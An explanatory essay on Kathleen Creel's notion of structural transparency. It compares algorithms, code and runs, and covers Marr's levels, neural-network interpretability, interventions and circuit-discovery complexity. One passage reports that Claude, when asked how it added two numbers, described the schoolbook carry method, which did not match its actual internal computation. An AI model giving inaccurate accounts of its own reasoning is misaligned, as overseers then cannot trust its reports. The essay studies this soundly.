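# Structural transparency: must we know how a system's steps interact to identify its algorithm?

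## What is the difference between what a system computes, its algorithm, its code and a single run?

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the parts and steps of a computational system work together to carry out its algorithm. The philosopher Kathleen Creel introduced the term in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, which distinguishes this knowledge from knowing which algorithm a system runs and from knowing what happened in a particular run. Opacity is the lack of any of these three kinds of knowledge. Machine learning has made the topic important in practice, because people now rely on systems whose algorithms nobody wrote down.

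The function a system computes, the algorithm it uses, the program that encodes the algorithm, and a single run of that program are four different things, though people don't usually distinguish them when they talk about computers. A simple arithmetic example shows the differences.

### Adding the numbers from 1 to n

A mathematical function pairs each input with an output. The function "sum the whole numbers from 1 to n" pairs 3 with 6 and 100 with 5,050. The pairs don't specify how to calculate 5,050 from 100.

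That requires an algorithm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes, roughly, as an explicit, step-by-step procedure. *What Is Algorithm Analysis?*, a page from Runestone Academy's online programming textbook, gives two algorithms for the summing function. One is a loop that starts a running total at 0 and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. The other uses the formula n(n+1)/2, so it adds 1 to n, multiplies the result by n, and halves the product. For n = 100, the formula works because the numbers from 1 to 100 form 50 pairs (1 and 100, 2 and 99, and so on), each with a sum of 101.

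For n = 100, the loop makes 100 additions. The formula makes one addition, one multiplication and one division, whatever n is. In every round of the loop, the machine must also advance a counter and check whether to stop, which brings the loop's total to about 300 elementary operations. The table compares the two procedures and includes the times that Runestone Academy measured for versions written in Java.

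| n | Sum | Additions in the loop | Operations in the formula | Time for the loop (seconds) | Time for the formula (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5,050 | 100 | 3 | – | – |
| 10,000 | 50,005,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 0.00012 | 0.0000088 |
| 100,000 | 5,000,050,000 | 100,000 | 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0000092 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000,500,000 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.012 | 0.0000082 |

It is less obvious where one algorithm stops and another begins. *Gauss's Day of Reckoning* (American Scientist, 2006), an essay on the legend that the schoolboy Carl Friedrich Gauss found the shortcut in class, describes several versions of it. One folds the series in the middle to make 50 pairs that each sum to 101, then multiplies 50 by 101. Another writes the series out twice, forwards and backwards, to make 100 such pairs, then halves the total. A third multiplies the average, 50½, by 100. These methods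 always give the same answer but produce different intermediate numbers, and there is no settled view on how finely to distinguish algorithms. The loop and the formula are different procedures on any reasonable count.

A program is an algorithm written in a programming language, and one algorithm can be written as many different programs. Runestone Academy gives two for the loop. In the first, the total is called "theSum" and the counter "i". In the second, the total is called "fred" and the counter "nancy", and each round copies the counter into another variable, "joanne", before adding it. The second program is harder to read and the copying is unnecessary, but it adds the same numbers in the same order.

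In the Python edition of the page, Open Book Project's *What Is Algorithm Analysis?*, the loop took about 0.0019 seconds to compute the sum up to 10,000, about fifteen times as long as in Java. Someone who judged by running time alone could easily mistake the Java and Python programs for different algorithms. Both editions warn against using timing to measure an algorithm because the result depends on the machine, the language and much else.

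A run is one execution of a program on one machine with one input. With n = 100, a run of the loop produces the totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, up to 4,950 and 5,050, while a run of the formula produces 101, then 10,100, then the same 5,050. Even runs of the same program on the same input can differ. When Runestone Academy's loop summed the numbers up to 10,000 twenty-five times in a row, the first trial took 0.003886 seconds and the last took 0.000124, because the Java system and the hardware had stored results for reuse. This difference depended on the state of the machine, so nobody could learn it from the code.

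### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists usually draw distinctions of this kind using David Marr's three levels of description. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires all three, and he explained them with a supermarket cash register. The level of computational theory covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds, and addition suits the job because the conditions that define it match what shoppers expect from a bill: an empty basket costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device does it, for instance by holding prices as Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying whenever a sum exceeds 9. The level of hardware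 implementation covers the wheels or transistors that physically carry out the algorithm.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the cash register, though the two share no parts, and two engineers built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that carries out the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe. Several algorithms can usually do the same task, and the choice among them depends partly on the representation. Multiplication, for example, is manageable in Arabic numerals but very awkward in Roman ones. In the summing example, the function belongs to the computational theory, and the loop and the formula belong to the level of representation and algorithm. Code and individual runs fit the scheme less well because Marr gave neither its own level.

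### Neural networks and their two algorithms

A neural network is a mathematical function composed of many small units, called neurons, in successive layers. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight specific to that connection, then adds up the results together with a constant. It then applies a simple fixed rule, the activation function, to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes on to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

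The output neuron of a perceptron, a design from 1958, gives 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is over a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, both weights are 1, and the threshold is 1.5. The output is then 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the neuron computes "and". Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it compute "or", so changing one number can change the function. A reader can see this at a glance with two weights and a threshold, but current language models have billions of weights.

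Engineers write a training procedure that sets those weights automatically. In supervised learning, the kind that Stein and Raidl discuss, engineers begin with examples labelled with the right answers, such as pictures of animals with the animals' names. They choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The training procedure, called gradient descent, starts from some initial weights, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The engineers then test the network on examples that they kept out of the training. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the text itself supplies the right answers for language models, because the network has to predict the next word or fragment of a word from the ones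 before it.

As Creel notes, a trained network therefore involves two algorithms, the training procedure that people wrote and whatever procedure the network learned without anyone writing it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes networks as learning parameters that implement "neural algorithms". It adds that developers need to design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

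Knowing how a system was trained is not enough to identify the procedure it learned. Stein and Raidl argue that training is sensitive to the initial weights and the data, so small differences at the start may grow into large ones later. They also argue that the training process is poorly understood, even by designers with full access to it.

In one sense, we already know the procedure a trained network carries out. It multiplies arrays of numbers, layer after layer, and anyone who has the weights can redo the arithmetic. Keller and Eisenmann accept that the hardware of language models is familiar, the software fixes the sequence of multiplications, and the training objective is explicit. But they think people still lack the procedure that underlies the network's decisions. Two networks of the same design go through the same sequence of multiplications even if one has learned to add and the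 other to translate. They differ only in their weights, and a person can't follow a list of a billion weights as a method for adding.

In a few cases researchers have found a description at the more useful level. A string of text in the programming language Python must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes models that learned this rule from Python code. Training forced most of their weights to zero, which left few connections to trace. The researchers found a small set of parts that detect the type of the opening mark, carry that information past the text in between, and reproduce the mark at the end. Those parts could do the task without the rest of the model, and the model failed when the researchers deleted the connections among them. These models were far smaller than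 the leading ones of their time, and OpenAI built them to be readable.

The procedure can also be one few people would guess. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found that one path computes the rough size of the answer while a parallel path determines its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Claude computes the same function as Marr's cash register but uses a different algorithm. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A learned procedure has no author who could explain it, and the system's own explanation may be wrong.

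### Interventions

A researcher can test whether an internal part of a system plays a suspected role by intervening on it, which means setting the part to a chosen value, letting the rest of the system run, and seeing what changes. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe an intervention as replacing the rule that normally determines the part's value with a constant. The part then no longer depends on anything that came before it, but the parts after it still follow their usual rules.

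Changing intermediate values can distinguish the two summing programs, even though they give the same output for every input when left alone. If we pause the loop with n = 100 after the fiftieth addition, when the total is 1,275, and set the total to 0, the remaining rounds add the numbers from 51 to 100 and the output is 3,775. If we run the formula with n = 100 and set either of its intermediate values, 101 or 10,100, to 0, the output is 0.

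The chosen value can be zero, but it is often the value the part would have had on a different input, in which case the operation is called an interchange intervention. For example, if we run the formula with n = 100 but replace 101 with 11, the value from a run with n = 10, the output is 550.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and identified internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model first works out the state and uses it to find the capital, rather than recalling "Austin" as a stored answer to a question about Dallas. But this is evidence about one step, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

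Experiments like these are far easier to do on artificial networks than on brains. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can observe and alter almost anything inside a network, limited by how much computation their tools require.

The programmer who writes an ordinary program can say which algorithm they meant it to carry out. The program may have bugs, but other people can check the code against that statement. No such statement exists for a learned program, so people have to work out the algorithm from the system itself. Can they do this without knowing how its parts and steps interact? And if they do know, does only one algorithm fit?

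## What is structural transparency?

Creel's three kinds of knowledge come from a 2020 paper in *Philosophy of Science* that deals mainly with the computer systems scientists use. One of Creel's examples is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, whose physicists keep about 100 of the 600 million collisions they detect each second. Some of them were considering using neural networks to choose which collisions to keep. The networks would be faster than the existing procedures, but nobody would be able to reconstruct why a network had kept one collision and discarded another.

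Creel gives two reasons for wanting to know how such a system works. First, on some leading accounts of scientific explanation, explaining a result means identifying the parts that produced it and the causal relations among them, which can't be learned from inputs and outputs alone. Second, errors are easier to find when people can inspect the process, and often there is no other way to check the answer. Creel's account covers only opacity that affects skilled people who work with a system. It excludes cases where a company keeps its code secret or a user lacks the training to read it.

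### The three forms

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the system turns an input into an output. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, this means knowing whether it adds them one at a time in a loop or uses the formula n(n+1)/2.

Creel's main example of functional opacity is genetic programming, a method that evolves programs instead of having people write them. The computer assembles programs from a large pool of fragments and tests them on a task. It keeps the programs that do best, swaps random fragments between them, alters other fragments at random, and repeats the test. The final program may work well but be long, complex and unintuitive. The people using the method know how the evolutionary process works and which general class of algorithm the program belongs to, but they may be unable to say which algorithm it runs.

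Programs that people write by hand can become functionally opaque too. A climate model combines many smaller models, of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Programmers often get these to work together with kludges, which are local fixes whose only justification is that they work. Creel takes this example from the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg. She points out that a climate model can appear to have a tidy algorithm when its kludges have changed the algorithm.

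Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program realises its algorithm. Someone can know the algorithm without knowing what the parts of a particular program are or how they fit together. In the badly written version of the summing loop, structural transparency would include knowing that "fred" holds the running total, "nancy" is the counter, and copying the counter into "joanne" doesn't affect the sum.

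Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel's hardware example is a type of telescope carried by balloon to measure the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation that fills the sky. At that height, powerful cosmic rays hit the electronics and flip bits, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The data can then be wrong even if the algorithm and the code are faultless. Engineers therefore use special circuits that resist these flips and can detect and repair any that occur.

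Her data example is the risk scores that courts use in bail and sentencing decisions, which often count a person's previous arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same offence, the scores will be biased. A defendant could read all of the code and still not find out why without knowing how the data was collected.

Creel also counts an experiment by Google researchers as a gain in run transparency. To find out what a network used to recognise objects in pictures, the researchers started from random noise, repeatedly altered the image and kept the version that the network rated closer to "dumbbell". The resulting dumbbells had forearms and biceps attached, and the researchers suspected that the training pictures had never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The experiment is an odd example of run transparency if the run is the network's classification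 of one picture, but a better one if the run is its training, because the experiment revealed a feature of the training data. Creel makes a similar split within functional transparency, between the training procedure and the learned procedure, and encourages others to subdivide her three forms where that helps.

Creel compares functional transparency to Marr's level of representation and algorithm, and run transparency to his level of hardware. She names no counterpart for structural transparency, which concerns the code between the two.

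### More than reading the code

For Creel, structural transparency requires understanding how the code as written brings about the result. This takes more than reading the code line by line, which a programmer who knows the language can do for almost any program.

The main reason is that every line can be clear while their combined effect is not. Most modern programs are divided into small units that each do one job, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and it is often easy to find out what each unit does. But a large program can behave in unexpected ways because of how its units affect one another, and then examining any single unit won't explain the behavior. The philosopher Paul Humphreys and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton had both tied transparency to a person's ability to follow the steps. Creel objects that someone could follow every step and still not understand how the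 steps interact to bring about the algorithm, or how much each contributed to the final result.

A program also has an unlimited number of possible inputs, so nobody can learn how it behaves by tracing them one at a time. To predict what it will do with a new input, or to find the source of a surprising output, a person needs a model of the whole system. Creel mentions software engineers' diagrams, in which boxes stand for the parts of a program and lines for the relations between them. Even someone who tried to trace every path would need such a diagram to know when they had finished. She therefore identifies structural transparency with knowledge of how the parts relate.

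Another difficulty is that code relies on other code. The programming language Python has ready-made functions for integration (calculating the area under a curve). If a programmer passes one of these functions a type of data that it handles differently than she expects, it still returns a number and gives no warning. She can read every line she wrote without finding the mistake, because it lies in the mismatch between her expectations and a function somebody else wrote. Errors of this general kind persisted in standard cosmology software until scientists compared two packages.

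One practical sign of structural understanding is being able to predict the effect of a change inside the program. For example, someone who understands the summing loop can work out how resetting its total partway through will affect the output, while someone who can only recite its lines may not be able to.

### Can each form exist without the others?

Creel claims the three forms are "dissociable", meaning a person can have any one without the others. She accepts that improving one will sometimes improve another, but denies that they are necessarily connected.

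The claim is most convincing for run transparency. The balloon scientists could know their algorithm and code perfectly without knowing that a cosmic ray had flipped a bit on a particular flight. Conversely, a technician could have a log of a run's machine, input and memory state without ever having seen the program. This second case is a little weaker because the log is only a partial record of the run. A complete record would include every intermediate value and would reveal a good deal about the program.

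We can also easily have functional transparency without structural transparency. Anyone who reads in a manual that a program adds the numbers with a loop knows the algorithm, even if they never open the file. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe a more interesting case, R2D2, which turns radio telescope data into pictures using a series of neural networks. Each network receives the latest picture and a record of what it fails to account for in the data. The network then produces a correction, which the system adds to the picture. Astronomers know this procedure and can inspect the picture after every stage, but they don't know how any of the networks computes its correction.

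Doboszewski and Elder apply Creel's distinction to another method, PRIMO, which astronomers used to make a sharper image of the black hole in the galaxy M87. PRIMO extracts recurring patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, then searches for the combination of patterns that best fits the telescope data. This technique is called dictionary learning, and PRIMO currently does it without a deep neural network. Doboszewski and Elder remark that using a deep network instead would make PRIMO more opaque "at the level of the realization of the algorithm". The algorithm itself would stay transparent if the engineers built the network so that its stages matched the steps of dictionary learning. If they only trained a network to produce the same images, they would know that it computed roughly the same function, but it might use a different procedure.

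The difficult case is structural transparency without functional transparency. Creel defines structural transparency as knowledge of how an algorithm is realised in code. Nobody can know how a program carries out the loop without knowing that it does, just as nobody can know how a bridge collapsed without knowing that it collapsed. Taken literally, then, the definition makes functional transparency part of structural transparency, and the forms are not fully independent.

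Creel argues for independence here in reply to Humphreys, who expected that breaking a model down into acceptable steps would also supply the explicit algorithm. She answers that it is easy to break any program down by line or by function, but that this often leaves the algorithm obscure. This seems right, but she also describes Humphreys's breakdown as only a partial form of structural transparency. Her argument therefore shows that a person can have part of structural transparency without knowing the algorithm, but not that a person can have all of it without knowing the algorithm.

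She also describes structural transparency more loosely, without mentioning an algorithm, as knowledge of the relations between a program's parts. This wording doesn't presuppose functional transparency, but in simple programs knowing these relations quickly leads to it. If someone understands that one part of a program adds 1 to n, the next multiplies the result by n, and the last halves the product, they know the algorithm. They might not realise that it adds up the numbers from 1 to n, but then they lack knowledge of the function it computes.

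The two definitions lead to different conclusions about Creel's neural network example. She says that people with access to the weights and the input could trace every neuron's response to an image and predict how the network will classify it. In this sense, they can know how the code realises the algorithm, at least for smaller networks. But they still wouldn't know why the network classifies the image successfully or how much each neuron contributed, so Creel concludes that they lack functional transparency.

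This is puzzling, because she had said that structural transparency includes knowing how much each step contributed. By that standard the network is structurally opaque too, so the example doesn't separate the two forms. It does if tracing the weights is enough for structural transparency, but that weaker standard requires little more than reading the code.

Creel's example makes more sense if we distinguish two algorithms: the network's arithmetic and the method it has learned for telling dogs from daffodils. People know the arithmetic and how the code realises it, but they usually know neither the learned method nor how the weights realise it. On this reading, the network is both functionally and structurally transparent at the level of the arithmetic, and neither at the level of the learned method. The two kinds of transparency then go together at each level, so they are less independent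 than Creel claims.

*Contextual Trust* (2023), a philosophical study of trust that uses explainable AI as a test case, raises a more practical doubt. It suggests that in some settings a model's source code will yield an acceptable description of the algorithm, though the algorithm will seldom reveal the code. Programmers ordinarily learn what an undocumented program does by reading its code, working out how the parts fit together, and recognising the algorithm along the way.

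### Being told the algorithm and finding it out

People can learn which algorithm a system runs by being told, for instance in a design document or a manual, or by working it out from the system itself. The clearest cases of functional transparency without structural transparency, such as someone reading the manual, depend on being told.

A manual describes the algorithm the programmer intended. If the programmer misunderstood an integration function, or if years of makeshift fixes have changed a climate model, the program runs a different algorithm and the manual's reader has a false belief. Comparing outputs would catch some of these errors, but not a manual that described the loop when the program used the formula, since both always give the same sum. To be sure the manual is right, somebody has to inspect the program or rely on another person who has, so the reader can do without structural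 transparency partly because the programmer had it.

Creel argues that a person may know an algorithm without knowing how the code realises it. This independence claim leaves open how the person came to know the algorithm. No programmer can explain the procedure used by the winner of a genetic programming contest or learned by a neural network, and Creel's claim doesn't settle whether people could discover such a procedure without studying how the parts interact.

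A programmer usually starts with an algorithm and then writes code to realise it, and Creel's definition suits this order well. But OpenAI's researchers had to trace the connections in small networks before they could describe the procedure the networks use to match quotation marks in Python. In such work, finding the algorithm and finding how the network realises it may be a single task.

### How later authors use the term

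Several later authors adopt Creel's vocabulary but not her claim of independence. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) ask when a computer's output can give mathematicians the same kind of knowledge as a proof. They call a program structurally transparent if people can survey its code and understand how the code produces results in accordance with its algorithm.

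Their model case is the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used to prove the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. The program worked through 1,834 cases and took more than a month of computer time. The proof was far too long to check by hand, but Duede and Davey consider the program fully transparent in both its algorithm and its structure. Appel and Haken knew the checking procedure and how the code carried it out, so at any moment they could in principle have said which case the computer had reached and what it was doing there.

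Duede and Davey contrast this with an imaginary neural network that judges whether graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, can be coloured with four colours. Even if the network had never made a mistake, a mathematician could at most say which graph it was processing, not how it was judging it. They consider the training procedure transparent both algorithmically and structurally, since students in a first machine learning course often write their own version. But they argue that the trained network is opaque at the algorithmic level "and, thus," at the structural level. This inference is valid only if structural transparency includes knowledge of the algorithm. Duede and Davey are therefore taking Creel's definition literally, and on that reading the two forms of transparency are not independent.

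Duede (2022) had already argued, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, that nobody can know which algorithm a deep network runs, because the algorithm developed during training. The paper concludes that nobody can therefore see how the weights realise the algorithm, even though every weight is open to inspection. The first claim is too strong as a general rule, because OpenAI's researchers have recovered a learned procedure, though only from small networks.

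Duede (2023) puts the point more carefully in another paper, *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, which describes a structurally opaque network as one in which it is unclear "whether or how" the weights implement high-level rules. The word "whether" allows that a network may follow no rules of the kind people are looking for. There would then be no algorithm at that level to identify, and no implementation of it to understand.

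Even when a system has an algorithm to identify, knowing how its parts interact may not be enough to make the system transparent. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif describes an observer who knows the rules by which each element of a computer model operates and how it interacts with the others. The model as a whole may still be opaque to that observer, because the interactions may be too complex to take in. Greif stresses that opacity is relative to the person, so a model that is opaque to one observer may be transparent to another with different knowledge or interests. This fits Creel's view that knowing the parts and their connections is not enough to understand how they work together.

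Greif also separates a model's computation from what the model represents. For Greif, an element of a computer model is more like a letter of the alphabet than a brushstroke in a painting. A brushstroke may depict something by itself, but a letter contributes to a meaning only as part of a word. The same elements can make up models of very different things. For example, the formula n(n+1)/2 gives both the sum of the numbers from 1 to n and the number of handshakes when n+1 people all greet one another. Someone could understand every step of a program that uses the formula, and how the steps fit together, without knowing whether its user was adding numbers or counting handshakes. Structural transparency in Creel's sense doesn't include knowing what a program is being used to represent.

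The word "structural" can also mean something different in work on AI regulation. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, treat a system as transparent to a person to the degree that its structure provides answers to the questions that person is entitled to ask. This structure is the flow of information through the whole decision process, including the people involved. They studied how a Swedish municipality recruits senior staff and drew the process as a network of steps, from application to final selection. A candidate might ask about the structure of the process, such as which criteria apply, or about a specific run of it, such as the stage at which they dropped out.

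Brännström and colleagues say that they use "structural" differently from Creel, and that their sense is often closer to her functional transparency for the parts of a process that computers carry out. They also leave aside whether the person can understand the answer, while for Creel understanding is essential. In the municipality's process, a recruiter scores each candidate by comparing the CV with a profile of the job's requirements. If a neural network did the scoring instead, a diagram at this level could still show a candidate which documents the score depended on, but not how the network calculated it from them.

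## Why is a complete record of the steps not enough?

Computers can log every operation they perform, and people can read the log as slowly as they like. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Paul Humphreys argued that a computation would, in principle, become transparent if we slowed it down until a human could examine every step. On this view, computer simulations are opaque because people can't examine every step in practice.

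Humphreys (2009) defined this idea in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, those that bear on whether and why to accept the result. It is essentially opaque to a kind of being if no being of that kind could ever know them all. Humphreys thought most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because nobody can examine and justify every computation in them.

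Which elements are relevant depends on how we divide a simulation into steps, and Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that we can do this in many ways. We can describe a climate simulation as one large computation, as a series of computations for successive moments, or as a vast number of single additions. Scientists can know the results of a few large steps, so the simulation isn't opaque under that description, and it is doubtful that anyone needs to know every addition. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. By that standard, a simulation could be opaque even to someone who had a log of every addition.

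In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) offers a stricter version of the step-following idea, in which we might call a model transparent if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction "in *reasonable* time". What counts as reasonable is subjective, but the limits of human ability narrow it to within several orders of magnitude. Lipton concludes that no type of model is transparent by nature. A very deep decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

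### Creel's objections

Creel first objects that the obstacle to understanding a computation is its size, not its speed. Even a trivial calculation runs too fast for anyone to watch, yet a programmer can understand it a moment later from the code and the logs. But checking a long computation line by line might take longer than a lifetime. If we ignore this and ask only what a person could do in principle, the criterion counts every program as transparent, because it is always possible to trace the path a program took.

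Lipton's time limit avoids this problem, but a traced path still connects only one input with one output. Suppose a decision tree asks 20 yes-or-no questions and has a different ending for each combination of answers. Anyone can follow one case through the tree in a minute or two, but will then know only one of its 1,048,576 endings. Creel gives the extreme example of a program whose only traceable path is the one where a failure immediately produces an error message. Nobody would call that program transparent. She allows that Lipton may have meant every path, but following them all would require already having a map of the program's parts.

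How much a single trace shows depends on the program. In the summing loop, every round is the same, so one trace with n = 10 shows nearly everything. A plain layered neural network performs the same multiplications on every input, so one trace shows every operation the network will ever perform, but it doesn't show how the network will respond to a different picture.

That leaves Creel's objection that someone who has checked every step may still not know how the steps interact or how much each contributed. One of Lipton's examples shows how this can happen even in a linear model, which just multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. The arithmetic of that step is clear, but someone who saw only a positive weight could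 conclude that vaccines cause flu.

Humphreys seems to have seen part of this difficulty. In his 2009 paper, he quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water, producing "a mountain of computer tape", and asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. In one sense the temperature is on the tape, because a physicist who knows that it depends on the average energy of the molecules' motion can calculate it. A reader without that concept wouldn't know what to calculate, however long they studied the tape.

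A review of *Extending Ourselves* (2004) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that Humphreys identifies two sources of opacity. A process may be too fast for people to follow, or there may be no explicit algorithm linking its inputs to its outputs. Slowing the process down removes only the first source.

### When the interaction is its own simplest description

Humphreys applied his slowing-down argument to processes he called computationally irreducible, which he described using a distinction from Marr. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, observed that some problems have a clean theory of what to compute and why, which people can state without mentioning any particular algorithm. He called this a Type 1 theory. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, has such a theory, and several algorithms carry it out. Marr used the term Type 2 theory for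 cases where many processes acting at once solve a problem and their "interaction is its own simplest description".

His main candidate was protein folding. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape as many forces act on it. Only a few of the possible interactions matter at any moment, but they are decisive. A simplified theory has to leave some interactions out, and if most of them are crucial at some stage, the theory will fail. The most promising studies in 1977 simulated the chain in detail until it settled. Neural networks have since become good at predicting the final shapes of proteins, but a trained network isn't a simplified theory of folding either.

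No short account of such a system can leave out most of the interactions and still explain what the system does. The system still has an algorithm, because the rules by which its processes act on one another are a procedure, and they may be far shorter than a log of a run. But since no summary of the rules exists, a person could know the algorithm only by knowing how the parts interact. Functional transparency would therefore require structural transparency. Even that knowledge might not help much with prediction, because, as Creel notes, there are irreducible computations whose output nobody can predict without completing them.

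It is hard to tell whether a given system is like this. Marr stressed that a Type 1 theory may exist even if no one has found it, and that a large, clumsy program can hide the decisions that are crucial to finding one. He also thought the two types were ends of a spectrum. He warned against trusting a neat theory just because it usually predicts correctly. His example was Béla Julesz's theory that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics. It fitted much of the data, but Julesz found textures that differ in these statistics and still look the same to people. Marr suspected that the true explanation was a rather messy set of grouping processes, quite different in nature from the theory that approximated it.

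### The microprocessor study

Neuroscientists would love to have a complete record of a brain at work. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what neuroscientists could learn from such a record by applying the field's standard methods to a microprocessor, a system that engineers already understand.

The system was the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, were connected. They used this wiring diagram to build a simulation accurate enough to run video games. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and researchers can alter any part of it. Jonas and Kording chose three games as the chip's "behaviours":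 Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated ten seconds of each, which covered only the start-up, with nobody playing.

They also said in advance that a satisfying answer would look like the account engineering students learn. In that account, the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, for instance to add the numbers in two small stores called registers. The part that adds is built from simpler adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

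In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and counted a game as stopped if the system failed to draw its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 had no effect. (These published figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 transistors help to perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and the result would probably not carry over to other games. A researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might wrongly conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

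The other analyses also found patterns, some of them real:

| Analysis | What it found | What was already known about the chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", including ones that store information | There is only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing activity with screen brightness | A few transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
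| Correlating the activity of 64 transistors | Very weak links between most pairs, but strong coordination overall | The underlying interactions are very simple |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms resembling those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | The influence runs both ways |
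| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

None of this came close to the textbook account. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a paper on how to study the brain, points out that disabling the processor's parts did not explain how it worked, even though an engineer can draw its operations as a flow chart.

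The disabling experiment had another problem. A processor carries out whatever instructions it receives, so the procedure specific to Donkey Kong is in the game's program, not the chip's wiring, and nobody could have found it by disabling transistors. Jonas and Kording might have found the general cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions, which they were looking for, but running whole games set many parts of that cycle working at once.

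Jonas and Kording conclude only that neuroscientists would not understand the chip with their current approaches. They used classic methods of the kind graduate students learn, and they suggest three ways to do better. Experimenters could control the code, for example by making the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation while they disable transistors. They could start from a better theory, since someone who expects the chip to contain adders can look for them. Or they could develop methods that search for parts within parts. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary from Stanford, suggests that researchers might reach an account of the chip that would satisfy an engineer if they described what each module does and combined this with the wiring diagram. But nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has this kind of hierarchy at all.

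These replies seem right, and they support Creel's view more than Humphreys's. The researchers already had every step, and they would have learned nothing by slowing the chip down further. They lacked a good guess about which groups of transistors form a part and how the parts work together, and experiments to test it.

### Finding the parts that matter

Researchers try to find such parts in neural networks by looking for circuits, which are subsets of neurons that produce a given behaviour. Ideally, a computer would do the searching. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard this search is for a computer with full access to a plain layered network.

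A circuit is "sufficient" if it gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so the useful task is to find a small sufficient circuit. Trying every subset is impractical, since even 100 neurons have more than 10^30 subsets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the task is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

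They proved similar results for many related tasks. The table gives a selection, where "intractable" means NP-hard or hard in a closely related sense.

| Task | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a small sufficient circuit | Intractable | Intractable, and in a harder class |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable | Intractable |
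| Find a small set of neurons whose activations on one input, copied into runs on others, reproduce the first input's output | Intractable | Intractable |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Intractable | Intractable |
| Find a sufficient circuit of any size, and one neuron in it whose removal breaks it | Tractable | Open |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Tractable | Open |

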